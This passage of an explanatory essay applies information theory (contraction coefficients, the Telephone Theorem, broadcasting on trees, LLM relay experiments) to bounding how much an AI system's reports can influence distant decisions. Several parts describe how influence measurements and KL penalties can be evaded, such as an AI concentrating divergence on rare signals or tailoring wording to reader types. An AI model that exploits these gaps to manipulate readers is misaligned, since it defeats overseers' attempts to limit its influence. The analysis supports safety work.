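Any two inputs produce the same blank when the message is lost, which happens with probability ε, and different outputs otherwise, so η_TV = 1 − ε. The blank is equally likely under both input distributions, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. Only the delivered messages contribute, which makes the output divergence exactly 1 − ε times the input divergence for every pair of distributions. All three coefficients therefore equal 1 − ε.

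A channel with η_KL = η never passes on more bits about any earlier variable U than an erasure channel that loses the message X with probability 1 − η. This is because the erasure channel passes on exactly η × I(U;X), and the strong data processing inequality limits the other channel to at most that amount. For example, an analyst who reverses one yes-or-no verdict in ten at random passes on no more bits than an assistant who loses 36 percent of the verdicts at random. The theorem about networks of channels builds on this comparison by treating each step as delivering either the whole message or nothing.

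The analyst is no better than the assistant in bits, but is the better channel for a single decision. Suppose the system answers yes half the time and someone has to guess its answer from one message. With the analyst's summary, the guess is right 90 percent of the time. With the assistant, the guess is right in the 64 percent of cases where the answer arrives and in half of the rest, or 82 percent in all. A safety case about one vote should therefore use η_TV, even though η_KL is more reassuring.

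### When the coefficient is 1

If two inputs lead to outputs that never coincide, Dobrushin's formula gives η_TV = 1. The KL coefficient is then also 1, because either both coefficients are 1 or neither is, as Polyanskiy and Wu note. In that case the strong inequality gives no tighter bound than the ordinary one. This happens often with computers. For example, a log file that records "yes" or "no" without error has a coefficient of 1.

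A channel can be noisy for most inputs and still have a coefficient of 1. Suppose the system may answer "sound", "unclear" or "unsound". The analyst always writes a favourable summary after "sound" and an unfavourable one after "unsound", and tosses a coin after "unclear". The coefficient is 1 because a system that uses only the two clear answers fully determines whether the summary is favourable.

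Fixing the reference can restore some guaranteed loss. If the reference gives the three answers equal probability, the chi-squared divergence from it always falls by at least a third. Rudolf Ahlswede and Péter Gács found a general test for channels with finitely many inputs and outputs. It uses a graph that links each answer the reference uses to every summary that answer can lead to. If the graph is connected, the coefficient for that reference is below 1. Here "unclear" connects the two halves of the graph, which stay separate if the reference never uses "unclear". But a coefficient below 1 only limits how far the system can move the summary away from that particular reference. The system can still choose between "sound" and "unsound", which conveys a full bit.

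Continuous quantities such as prices or sensor readings are usually modeled with Gaussian noise, the bell-curve error that results from many small independent disturbances. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the total variation between the outputs of two inputs a distance d apart is the probability that the noise lies within d/2 of zero, which is 0.68 for d = 2 and 0.997 for d = 6. The total variation approaches 1 as d grows, but if the signal stays within a fixed range, d is limited and the coefficient is below 1.

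Often the only limit is on average power, the mean of the squared signal. The coefficient is then 1, however low the limit is. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014) show this in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* with a signal that is almost always zero and occasionally very large. Suppose the system sends 5 on 4 percent of occasions, the reference sends −5 on 4 percent, and both otherwise send zero. Each has a mean square of 0.04 × 25 = 1. The total variation is 0.04 before the noise and almost exactly 0.04 after it, because noise hardly ever turns 5 into −5. Making the nonzero values rarer and larger brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 1.

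The trick works only for small amounts of influence, however, because a signal can't be loud and frequent on the same power. Polyanskiy and Wu therefore replace the single coefficient with a curve, which they call the Dobrushin curve. It gives the most total variation that can come out for each amount that goes in. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean-square limit of a, the curve is

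F(t) = t × Pr(|noise| ≤ √(a/t))

With a = 1 it gives these values:

| Total variation going in | Most that can come out | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.421 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.239 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.0998 | 99.8% |

Some influence is lost in every row, but a system content with a tenth of the maximum loses almost none of it.

KL divergence doesn't obey even a curve of this kind, because small divergences can pass through power-limited Gaussian noise with no guaranteed loss. A system can concentrate its divergence on rare events. This is the same weakness that made KL penalties unreliable earlier. If the system sends 10 once in a hundred occasions and the reference sends it once in two million, the divergence is about 0.13 bits. Nearly all of it survives, because the noise almost never hides a signal that large. Rarer and larger signals lose even less while keeping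 the divergence the same.

Mutual information behaves better because it measures each message against the system's own average behaviour, which already includes the loud signals. A system that sends one loud signal per hundred occasions and is otherwise silent can convey at most 0.081 bits per occasion. Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels*, proved that mutual information always shrinks under an average power limit unless the noise is perfectly distinguishable from a shifted copy of itself. Noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 is an exception. A signal of 0 gives an output between 0 and 1, and a signal of 1 gives an output between 1 and 2, so a receiver can read the signal perfectly. Gaussian noise always causes a loss, but the guaranteed loss is tiny when the amount of information is small. If the signal is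 spread over infinitely many Gaussian coordinates, the guarantee disappears.

Curves also give tighter bounds than the linear inequality for channels whose coefficient is below 1. For a binary symmetric channel with a coefficient of 0.64, the linear inequality allows up to 0.64 bits to survive out of 1, and 0.32 out of 0.5. The exact curve that Calmon and colleagues derive for this channel allows at most 0.531 and 0.303 bits.

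### The part of the output that ignores the input

The analyst who reverses 10% of verdicts behaves exactly like one who copies the system's answer 80% of the time and tosses a coin the other 20%. Copying makes the summary match the system's answer 80% of the time, and half the coin tosses add another 10%. The summary is therefore independent of the system's answer 20% of the time.

The Doeblin coefficient τ is the largest share of the output that can be treated as random and independent of the input. It is the sum of the smallest probabilities that each output has under any input, which for the analyst is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures* (Makur and Singh, 2023) describes τ as the highest loss rate at which an erasure channel can still imitate the original channel, with the receiver filling in the blanks at random. This comparison is stricter than the one based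 on η_KL and holds for single decisions as well as for bits, so an assistant who loses 20 percent of the answers is at least as good as the analyst for any purpose.

Dobrushin's coefficient, η_TV, is never more than 1 − τ. They are equal when there are two inputs, but with more inputs η_TV can be much smaller. Suppose the system names the worst of three suppliers and the analyst recommends one of the other two at random. Any two answers share one possible recommendation, which has probability one half under both, so η_TV = 0.5. But the analyst never recommends the supplier named as worst, so each supplier has probability zero under one of the answers. This makes τ = 0, and 1 − τ is then 1, which is a trivial bound. *Computational Aspects of the Trace Norm Contraction Coefficient* (2025), which studies the same question for quantum channels, also notes how loose this bound can be.

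In return, τ covers every possible input at once. Makur and Singh show that, with suitably shared random numbers, the outputs for all inputs coincide with probability τ. For an AI system, this would mean that at least a fraction τ of the time, the outcome would have been the same whatever the system had written. Dobrushin's coefficient gives this guarantee only for two messages at a time.

Gaussian noise has a Doeblin coefficient of zero if the signal is unlimited, because no output is reasonably likely under every input. In *Doeblin Curves*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this problem much as Polyanskiy and Wu did for Dobrushin's coefficient. Given the share of probability that a collection of input distributions don't have in common, their curve gives the largest such share that can remain among the output distributions.

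Without a constraint on the inputs, the curve is a straight line with slope 1 − τ, so it adds no new information. A power limit bends the curve. If the limit applies on each occasion to the member of the collection with the largest magnitude, the curve for Gaussian noise matches the one for pairs, so the values in the table hold for any number of alternatives. Lee and colleagues also derive the curves for Laplace and Cauchy noise, which have heavier tails. With a power limit of 1 and every noise at scale 1, an input value of 0.5 falls to at most 0.42 under Gaussian noise, 0.38 under Laplace noise and 0.30 under Cauchy noise.

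One application is to machine learning, where some training methods add random noise to every update of a model, often to protect the privacy of the people in the data. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) treats each update as a noisy channel and uses contraction coefficients to bound how much the finished model can depend on any one training example. Lee and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to models whose parameters have no fixed range. The coefficients are 1 for these models, so only a curve shows any loss.

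### Assigning a coefficient to a real step

The training case is tractable because engineers choose the noise and know its distribution. Wang and colleagues use that knowledge to avoid estimating the underlying information measures from data, which they say would be intractable. When a manager reads a report, nobody knows the distribution of the noise. None of these theorems is about human readers, so applying them to people is an extrapolation.

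To assign a coefficient, one would need to list the reports the system could produce and the responses that matter, such as a vote for or against the purchase, and then find the probability of each response to each report. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Strong Data Processing Constant is Achieved by Binary Inputs*, prove that two inputs are always enough to reach the worst case, for both KL divergence and total variation. One therefore only needs to find the two reports whose effects are easiest to tell apart.

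To compare two reports, we multiply the probabilities they give to the same response, take the square root, and add up the results over all responses. If B is the smallest total for any pair of reports, η_KL lies between 1 − B and 1 − B². The analyst has B = 0.6, so η_KL is between 0.4 and 0.64. When only two responses are possible, η_KL equals the upper bound.

Testing one pair of reports would be practical. If 100 comparable managers read one report and 100 read the other, and 90 of the first group and 10 of the second vote yes, the estimate of η_TV from that pair is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.04. But a report containing ten yes-or-no findings has 1,024 possible versions and 523,776 pairs of versions, and free text has vastly more. Apart from sampling error, testing only some of the pairs gives a lower bound on η_TV, whereas a limit on influence requires an upper bound.

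Random sampling tends to miss the worst case. Lee and colleagues tested a million randomly chosen sets of input distributions on a simulated channel with five inputs and five outputs. The outputs contracted noticeably more than the worst-case curve required. An AI system trained to get results has no reason to write random reports, and may well find the unusual wording that influences readers most.

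Detailed responses cause the opposite error. If each manager writes a page of comments, no two pages will be identical, so a naive comparison will show no overlap between any two reports and give a coefficient of 1. Recording only the vote solves this, but the figure then excludes anything else the comments might affect.

Pooling data from different readers can hide influence completely. Suppose half the managers always follow the report and the other half always do the reverse. Half the votes are then yes whatever the report recommends, so the estimated coefficient is zero. But a system that knows which type of manager it is writing to controls every vote. To detect this, the experiment would have to measure each type of reader separately, including types that the experimenters haven't thought of.

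It is easier to design the step so that the coefficient is known. If the system can send only two messages, only one pair needs testing. If a random device withholds 36 percent of the answers, the coefficient for that step is known to be 0.64 without any experiment on readers, but the company also loses 36 percent of the good advice.

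## What survives a long chain of steps

A step with a coefficient of 0.64 leaves a good deal of influence, but ten such steps leave very little. The strong data processing inequality applies again at every step, so if each step has the coefficient η, then after n steps

D(Xₙ) ≤ ηⁿ × D(X₀)

Suppose the system's verdict on the supplier passes through a chain of people, each of whom reverses one verdict in ten. One bit of influence shrinks to at most 0.64¹⁰ ≈ 0.012 bits after ten people and at most 0.64²⁰ ≈ 0.00013 bits after twenty. Each step multiplies total variation by 0.8, so after twenty steps the system can change the probability of any event by at most 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

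We can also calculate the exact effect here, because a chain of binary symmetric channels is equivalent to a single one with a higher error rate. After twenty steps, a system that always says yes raises the chance of a yes vote from 50 percent to about 50.6 percent. An investigator would need votes from about 30,000 such companies for that shift to reach two standard errors.

The error rate of the steps matters as much as their number. For chains of binary symmetric channels, the largest possible change in the probability of any event is:

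| Verdicts reversed at each step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.012 | 2 in 10 billion | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

As a rule of thumb, the change falls to about a third of its original size after 1/(2δ) steps. That is five steps if each person reverses one verdict in ten, and 500 if each reverses one in 1,000.

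The decay is guaranteed to be exponential only if the coefficients stay below some number less than 1. A channel with Gaussian noise and a limit on average power has a coefficient of 1, and its decay can be extremely slow. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) describes a scheme in which each relay compares its input with a well-chosen threshold. The information left after m steps then falls only like log log m / log m, which drops by about a third between a thousand steps and a million.

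### Steps that become more reliable

If the steps differ, we multiply their coefficients. As the chain grows, the product can approach a limit above zero, provided the steps improve fast enough. Suppose the first step loses 1/4 of the bits, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on. The fraction left after n steps is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which approaches one half. If the losses are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction left is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero even though the later steps are almost perfect.

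What separates the two cases is whether the losses, 1 − η, have a finite sum. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the losses, so an infinite sum forces it to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some step onwards the remaining losses add up to less than one half. A product of such factors is at least 1 minus the total of the losses, so more than half of what reached that step is never lost. (This assumes that no earlier coefficient was zero.)

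Influence in an organization may well follow the first pattern. A verdict might pass through a hurried conversation and a half-remembered meeting, then enter a contract and a database that nobody misreads. Most of the loss happens in the conversation and the meeting, and whatever reaches the database can stay there for decades.

A product above zero doesn't guarantee that anything survives, however. Information has to get through every step, but each coefficient reflects only the kind of information its own step preserves best. Suppose one clerk passes on the system's verdict perfectly but replaces the date at random, and the next passes on the date perfectly but replaces the verdict at random. Each clerk has a coefficient of 1, so the product is 1, but nothing the system wrote gets past both.

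*Information Theory of Molecular Communication* reports an exact version of this for one channel repeated many times. If each relay can only process blocks of a fixed length, the capacity of the whole chain falls exponentially to the channel's zero-error capacity, which is the rate at which it can carry information with no chance of a mistake. The zero-error capacity is zero for a binary symmetric channel with δ = 0.1, and one bit for the analyst who tosses a coin after "unclear" but never confuses "sound" with "unsound".

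### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth proved a more general result about what survives, which he named the Telephone Theorem after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message after n steps, and assume that the successive messages form a Markov chain.

By the data processing inequality, the information that Mₙ carries about M₀ can't increase with n. It also can't fall below zero, so it must converge to a limit, and the amount lost at each step approaches zero as n grows.

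The second half of the argument asks what a step with no loss looks like. Someone who sees both Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ knows no more about M₀ than someone who sees only Mₙ, because the chain is Markov. If the step lost nothing, they also know no more than someone who sees only Mₙ₊₁. All three observers must therefore assign the same probabilities to every possible original message. Writing fₙ(Mₙ) for the full list of those probabilities, we get

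fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, because a quantity calculated from one layer determines the same quantity in the next. In the party game, the message's length would be such a quantity if every player garbled the words but kept the length the same. In the limit, only information carried by such constraints survives.

His main example is a sealed box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so even a tiny uncertainty about their positions soon grows until the original positions are useless for prediction. But the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Someone who wants to predict the state of the gas a year from now needs these three numbers, and would gain nothing from today's molecular detail.

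The theorem grew out of this sort of physics. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth recalls finding that only deterministic constraints conserve information perfectly. He dropped the idea because he wanted results for systems with randomness. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realized that the information crossing them has to level off, which brings back the same condition.

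We can apply the theorem to an AI system by letting M₀ be a coin toss that decides whether the system is switched on. Then fₙ(Mₙ) gives the odds an investigator at step n would assign to the system having been switched on. Any influence that survives indefinitely must show up in odds that eventually stop changing from one step to the next. This application is an inference, since Wentworth was studying which summaries of the world are useful for prediction.

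### Objections to the theorem

One reader thought the theorem was close to a tautology, because it amounts to the claim that whatever isn't lost is kept and that one can't go on losing a finite amount of information forever. The reader still found the result interesting and the proof non-trivial. The complaint seems partly fair, because the theorem doesn't identify the surviving quantities in any particular system, and researchers still have to find them, as physicists did for gases.

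Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, warn against reading too much into the constraints. The theorem holds even for a chain that copies everything perfectly, where the "summary" passed along is as large as the original. So it does not establish the claim Wentworth had cited it for, that distant parts of a large system interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary, meaning one with few numbers. Wentworth later agreed that he had relied on intuitions from physics for that claim.

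The constraints needn't hold exactly at any finite step either. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the two sides of the equation may differ as long as the difference shrinks towards zero. This can happen when many noisy copies together carry a quantity.

For safety, the more serious gap is that the theorem gives no rate. If each step reverses one verdict in 1,000, the system's influence vanishes in the limit, but after 100 steps the system can still change the probability of an event by 0.82. Several critics made this point. One asked whether it would be better to measure how far information travels than to ask whether it travels forever, and another complained that the infinite result isn't the limit of any useful statement about finite chains. The strong data processing inequality does give a rate, so it is more useful than the theorem wherever someone can establish a coefficient.

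Another reader objected that real conversations aren't like the party game. If you mishear something, you can ask the speaker to repeat it, perhaps a month later. An insight can also be lost until someone rediscovers it and writes a book.

If the manager can go back to the system's original answer, that answer belongs in the layer along with the summary, and there may be very little loss for the theorem to describe. Rediscovery need not preserve the system's influence. If people would have had the same idea whether or not the system had mentioned it, the idea is just as common under the reference distribution, and an investigator can learn nothing about the system from its return.

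### Detailed control and lasting effects

*Natural Abstractions*, the main essay by the same three critics, illustrates the difference between fine and coarse information with a mouse fleeing from a cat. Noise quickly washes out the effects of the cat's individual hairs, so the mouse has no use for information about the hairs, whereas the cat's position and direction have stable effects.

The same should be true of an AI system's outputs. The adjectives in its report on the supplier will probably make no detectable difference to the company in ten years. But if the report led the company to buy the supplier, the company may still own it then. Ownership, bank balances and laws tend to persist until something changes them, and the extinction of a species is permanent. A system can have a lasting effect on these even if almost every detail of what it wrote is lost.

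Arranging a distant situation in detail takes many bits, and most of them would have to get through every step. But whether a company still exists is a single bit, of a kind that lasts. The theorem therefore gives more reason to doubt that a system could control the distant future in detail than that it could do permanent damage.

In a chaotic system, a small cause can change what happens without giving anyone control over it. A butterfly's wing-flap might alter a hurricane's path, but nobody knows what all the other butterflies are doing. The flap therefore leaves the probabilities of the various paths almost unchanged, and its influence is close to zero.

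It can also be hard to tell which quantities will last. Wentworth found that approximating a system's behaviour within small regions can't be used to calculate what chaos erases, because chaos depends on how trajectories leave a region and later return to it. Markets and governments have no list of conserved quantities like the one for a gas, and studying small pieces of them may not produce one.

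### Texts that language models rewrite many times

Language models make it easy to run a long chain and read its output. If each model call sees only the instruction and the previous text, the sequence of texts is a Markov chain. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) model repeated rewriting this way in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, with each possible sentence as a state, and apply the data processing inequality to the chain.

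When the same channel acts at every step, the chain may approach a stationary distribution, which a further step leaves unchanged. Polyanskiy and Wu note that the approach is exponentially fast if the coefficient relative to that distribution is below 1. The stationary distribution is a property of the channel, so a text that reaches it reflects the model and the instruction and retains nothing of the original. But a chain can also cycle forever, or it can have several separate groups of states that it never leaves once inside, in which case the final text still depends on where the chain began. Geng and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a chain of language models avoids either case.

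Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of convergence in an early experiment, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave 20 human-written texts to six models with instructions to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue each one. Each output became the next input for 50 generations, and they ran every combination five times. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

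For each property, they fitted a straight line predicting its final value from its original value. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences between the original texts survived in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that the original value had no effect on the final one. The attractor is the value that texts drift towards, and they defined its strength as one minus the size of the slope. Strength measures how much a chain reduces the original differences on average, while a contraction coefficient describes the worst case.

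Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to nearly zero. Looser instructions produced more forgetting, with the most under "continue" and the least under "rephrase". GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer. Since the original texts were the same, these differences must come from the models.

The wording that survives a long chain also seems to come mostly from the models. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row and settled into a two-step cycle, in which each version closely resembled the one two steps earlier. Neither switching randomly between four prompts nor alternating between four models broke the cycle, so the models appear to share some preferred forms.

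Over successive rounds, predicting each text from the one that followed it also became easier, until it was almost as easy as predicting forwards. This is roughly what one would expect from the Telephone Theorem, with large losses at first and small ones later. The models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve the meaning best.

Geng and colleagues tested models that always choose the most likely next word. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The prologue came from the original sentence and could remain forever, while the choice of verbs depended on the model. With random sampling, such exact repetition took longer to appear, and 50 rounds produced many more distinct sentences.

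Meaning can also drift far. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated short documents from English into another language and back 100 times. One news story began with a court fining a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, it was a bus that was fined in the story. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a large rock that had caused an explosion. The number 50,000 was preserved, but it had changed from the car's value in pounds to a compensation payment in dollars.

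The loss depended heavily on the intermediate language. With Llama-3.1-8B, news stories lost factual accuracy about four times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Stricter prompts and lower sampling temperatures, which make a model's choices less random, reduced the distortion.

### Which facts get through

For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries and marked 26 details in it. They then passed the article through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing each call to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Over 100 runs, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The final texts were about 50 words long.

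The name of the city survived in every run. Hedges, quotations and percentages typically disappeared within three steps. A warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could therefore become a statement that it would increase. Readers found texts that had been through such chains more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how confidence changes over a chain. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners with the same factual content, ranging from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2 at the start, but all scored around 4.4 after 100 relays, so the final level depended on the model rather than the original text.

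Even so, a trace of the original remained. The gap between the more assertive half of the texts and the less assertive half had shrunk from 3.06 points to 0.25. If the scores in each half follow bell curves of equal width, someone who saw only a final score could correctly guess which half the original came from about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. By this measure, an author's tone has very little influence on the final text, far less than the company whose model does the relaying.

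Much of this forgetting probably comes from the instruction to select what is important. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told models to pass on a complete briefing containing twelve facts. After six steps, a strong model still had at least 97 percent of the facts in every format tested, and almost all of the loss occurred when it first put the briefing into the required format. When told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word, it lost nothing. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 61 to 82 percent. Most of the earlier experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their loss rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform under careful instructions.

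False information survived just as well. After the third step, Zeng replaced one person's name with a plausible but wrong one and let the small model continue for three more steps. The wrong name survived in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. The right name had already lasted three steps in these chains, so it was probably an easy detail to preserve. But nothing else in the briefing showed that the new name was wrong, so even a perfect relay could not have corrected it. The claim about a match against West Ham that never took place was similar, although people passed that one on.

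### Going back to the record

In the experiments so far, the original contained all the relevant information, and the chain could only lose it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied chains whose agents also learn as they go. Liu built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules and had a chain of eight agents play each one. Each agent played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history.

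All six models learned less in the chain, which by the end did about as well as the single agent had done after roughly four rounds. The main obstacle was that each agent had seen only one round and the previous note. A rule that takes several rounds to recognize could be lost because no single writer had enough evidence to see it. The length of the notes mattered less, since the designer had explained the rules in notes of at most 300 characters. Telling the agents to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

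Liu then let each agent read the full record of all earlier rounds when writing its note, while the next agent still received only 300 characters. In the games where the chain had lost most, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss. With one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of the rules stated correctly in the notes rose from 24 to 47 percent. An organization could easily undo the decay in a chain of summaries in a similar way. If it kept the AI system's original outputs on file and consulted them at each step, much of their influence would get through.

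## How influence adds up over many paths

A file that people consult at every step gives the system's answer a second route to the vote. Most influence has many routes, and the loss along one is a poor guide to the loss along all of them together. If two analysts independently summarize the system's verdict on the supplier, and each reverses one verdict in ten, both are wrong only one time in a hundred. Someone who reads both summaries therefore learns more about the verdict than someone who reads one.

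### Deleting nodes at random

Polyanskiy and Wu prove a bound for any network of channels without loops. Each variable is a node, with arrows running into it from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. People who answer each other form a loop, but giving each person a new node at every time step removes it. A node's contraction coefficient describes the joint channel from all its parents to that node.

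Site percolation randomly keeps or deletes each node, independently of the rest. Suppose the source always stays and every other node is kept with a probability equal to its coefficient. The contraction coefficient from the source to any set of nodes is then at most the probability that an unbroken path still connects the source to that set.

In a chain, the path is unbroken only if every node remains, so the bound is the product of the coefficients. With two analysts in parallel, each with coefficient 0.64, the verdict fails to reach the reader only if both are removed. This happens with probability 0.36² ≈ 0.13, so the bound is 0.87. For k parallel channels with coefficient η, the bound is 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ, which equals 2η − η² when k = 2. The bound is somewhat loose, since the exact coefficient for the two analysts is 0.78.

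The proof removes the last node of the network and repeats. Let U be anything that affects the network only through the source, V the nodes someone already sees, and W a further node with no path leading from it to V. Looking at W as well can only tell this person something that W's parents would have told them. By the strong data processing inequality, they gain at most a fraction η of what they would have gained by looking at the parents directly, where η is W's coefficient. Adding this gain to what they already knew gives

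I(U; V and W) ≤ (1 − η) × I(U; V) + η × I(U; V and the parents of W)

The probability of an unbroken path satisfies the same rule with an equals sign. With probability 1 − η, W disappears and the path has to reach V. If W stays, the path only has to reach V or a parent of W. So we can replace W with its parents, then do the same to the last of the remaining nodes, until only the source is left and both quantities equal 1. *Conditional contraction coefficients and their applications to quantum networks* (Hirche, George and colleagues, 2026) extends this step to quantum systems.

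Polyanskiy and Wu prove the same bound for total variation, using Dobrushin's coefficients instead. For the two analysts, the bound is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, but the exact figure is 0.8, the same as for one analyst. When the summaries disagree, the reader's guess is only 50 percent accurate, and this loss cancels the accuracy gained when they agree. A second analyst therefore gives the reader more information about the verdict without making the reader's best guess more accurate. A third analyst raises that accuracy from 90 percent to 97 percent.

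Adding paths can't raise the coefficient above the limit set by a bottleneck. If all the summaries go to one manager, and one time in ten the manager's yes-or-no conclusion is the opposite of what they imply, the coefficient can't exceed 0.64, however many analysts there are. A perfect copy has a coefficient of 1 and never disappears, so a single path made of perfect copies makes the bound useless.

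*Maxflow-Based Bounds for Low-Rate Information Propagation over Noisy Networks* (Ling and Scarlett, 2023) covers networks whose intermediaries can use codes to send one bit over many rounds. For symmetric channels, the rate at which errors become rarer equals the largest flow the network could carry if its links were pipes. Parallel paths therefore add to this rate, and the narrowest cut through the network limits it.

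### Summing over the paths

An older, looser bound is often easier to calculate. *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (Evans and Schulman, 1999) used it to study how much noise a computer circuit can tolerate while still giving reliable answers. To calculate the bound, we multiply the coefficients along each path from the source and add up the products. For two parallel channels this gives 2η instead of 2η − η².

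The table compares the bounds when every person has a coefficient of 0.64:

| What the observer sees | Percolation bound | Path sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts' summaries | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| A summary and a document three steps further from the source than the answer | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| The ends of 10 separate chains of ten people | 0.109 | 0.115 |
| The ends of 100 separate chains of ten people | 0.69 | 1.15 |

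In the second row, the document's author worked from notes on the summary, so the document can add nothing to what the summary already shows, but the path sum still counts it. A coefficient can't exceed 1, so the path sum also gives no limit in the first and last rows. When the paths are few and weak, as in the third row, the path sum is almost as good as the percolation bound.

The last row shows that a single path can greatly understate the combined influence. Someone who sees the end of one chain can guess the original verdict with 55 percent accuracy, but someone who sees the ends of all 100 and goes with the majority is right about 86 percent of the time.

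### Trees of copies

The number of paths can also grow as the message travels. Suppose everyone who hears the verdict tells b other people, each of whom mishears it with probability δ. After n rounds there are bⁿ people, and the coefficient of each path is (1 − 2δ)²ⁿ, so the path sum is

(b(1 − 2δ)²)ⁿ

If b(1 − 2δ)² is below 1, the upper bound on how much information people hold about the original verdict shrinks toward zero with each round. With b = 2 and δ = 0.2, this factor is 0.72, and after 20 rounds more than a million people together hold at most 0.0014 bits about the verdict.

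With δ = 0.1 the factor is 1.28, so the path sum grows without limit. That growth alone doesn't prove that the information survives, but *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman, 2000) shows that it does. The paper proves that 1 is the exact threshold for trees of every shape, with b replaced by a suitable average if some people tell more listeners than others. In 1995, Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov had solved the regular case, where everyone tells the same number of listeners. For b = 2, the threshold is an error rate of about 14.6 percent.

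Every single path fades on both sides of the threshold, exactly as a lone chain does.

The surviving information about the original verdict is in the average answer. Score each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and suppose the original verdict was yes. The expected average score, which is the signal, is multiplied by 1 − 2δ each round, or 0.8 at δ = 0.1. Doubling the number of people each round divides the random scatter from the latest round's errors by √2, leaving about 0.71 of it, so the signal fades more slowly than the scatter. At δ = 0.2 the signal keeps only 0.6 of its size per round, so it fades faster than the scatter and is eventually lost in it. If the number of people instead grows by a factor of b each round, the signal fades more slowly when 1 − 2δ > 1/√b. Squaring both sides gives the threshold condition, (1 − 2δ)² > 1/b.

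The crowd doesn't become certain of the verdict as it grows, because whole branches copy the errors made in the first few rounds, and these never average out. Evans and colleagues treat the tree as an electrical circuit to obtain a lower limit on how well one can guess its root. For b = 2 and δ = 0.1, the majority in any round, however late, is right at least 72 percent of the time.

This wasn't obvious to experts. The same mathematics describes a model of magnets on a tree, and in 1975 Spitzer published a claim implying that the information always dies out on regular trees. Kamae's counterexample appeared two years later.

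The threshold also depends on the kind of message and noise. Polyanskiy and Wu show that there is no threshold with Gaussian noise and a limit on average power, so some information can reach any depth of a binary tree however weak the signal is. This fits their earlier finding that such channels can have a coefficient of 1.

A message with many possible values survives more easily than a yes-or-no verdict. Mishearing one verdict in five is equivalent to copying each verdict with probability 0.6 and otherwise tossing a coin. Suppose the message is instead a supplier's name, and each listener repeats it with probability λ = 0.6 and otherwise picks a name at random from a very long list. Lee (2026) proves in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* that as the list grows, the condition for survival becomes bλ > 1 instead of bλ² > 1. With b = 2, bλ is 1.2 and bλ² is 0.72, so the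 name can survive where the verdict is lost.

Random mistakes rarely match, so if the same unusual name turns up in two separate branches, it almost certainly came from the person where the branches meet. This can work even when most of the final reports are wrong, provided that the tree is deep enough and the errors are spread over many wrong names. A distinctive false claim may therefore be easier to trace back through a crowd than an opinion is.

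In a tree, each person hears the message from only one other person. *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids* proposes that networks in which each person combines several noisy signals are arguably better models of real social networks.

In this 2020 paper, each member merges the signals by a simple rule. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2018) shows that merging, for example by majority vote, can preserve one bit of information with far fewer copies than a tree needs.

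### Copying a piece of string

Wentworth's example of a Telephone Theorem constraint that holds only in the limit is a tree of copies. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then does the same with each new piece, and so on. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ.

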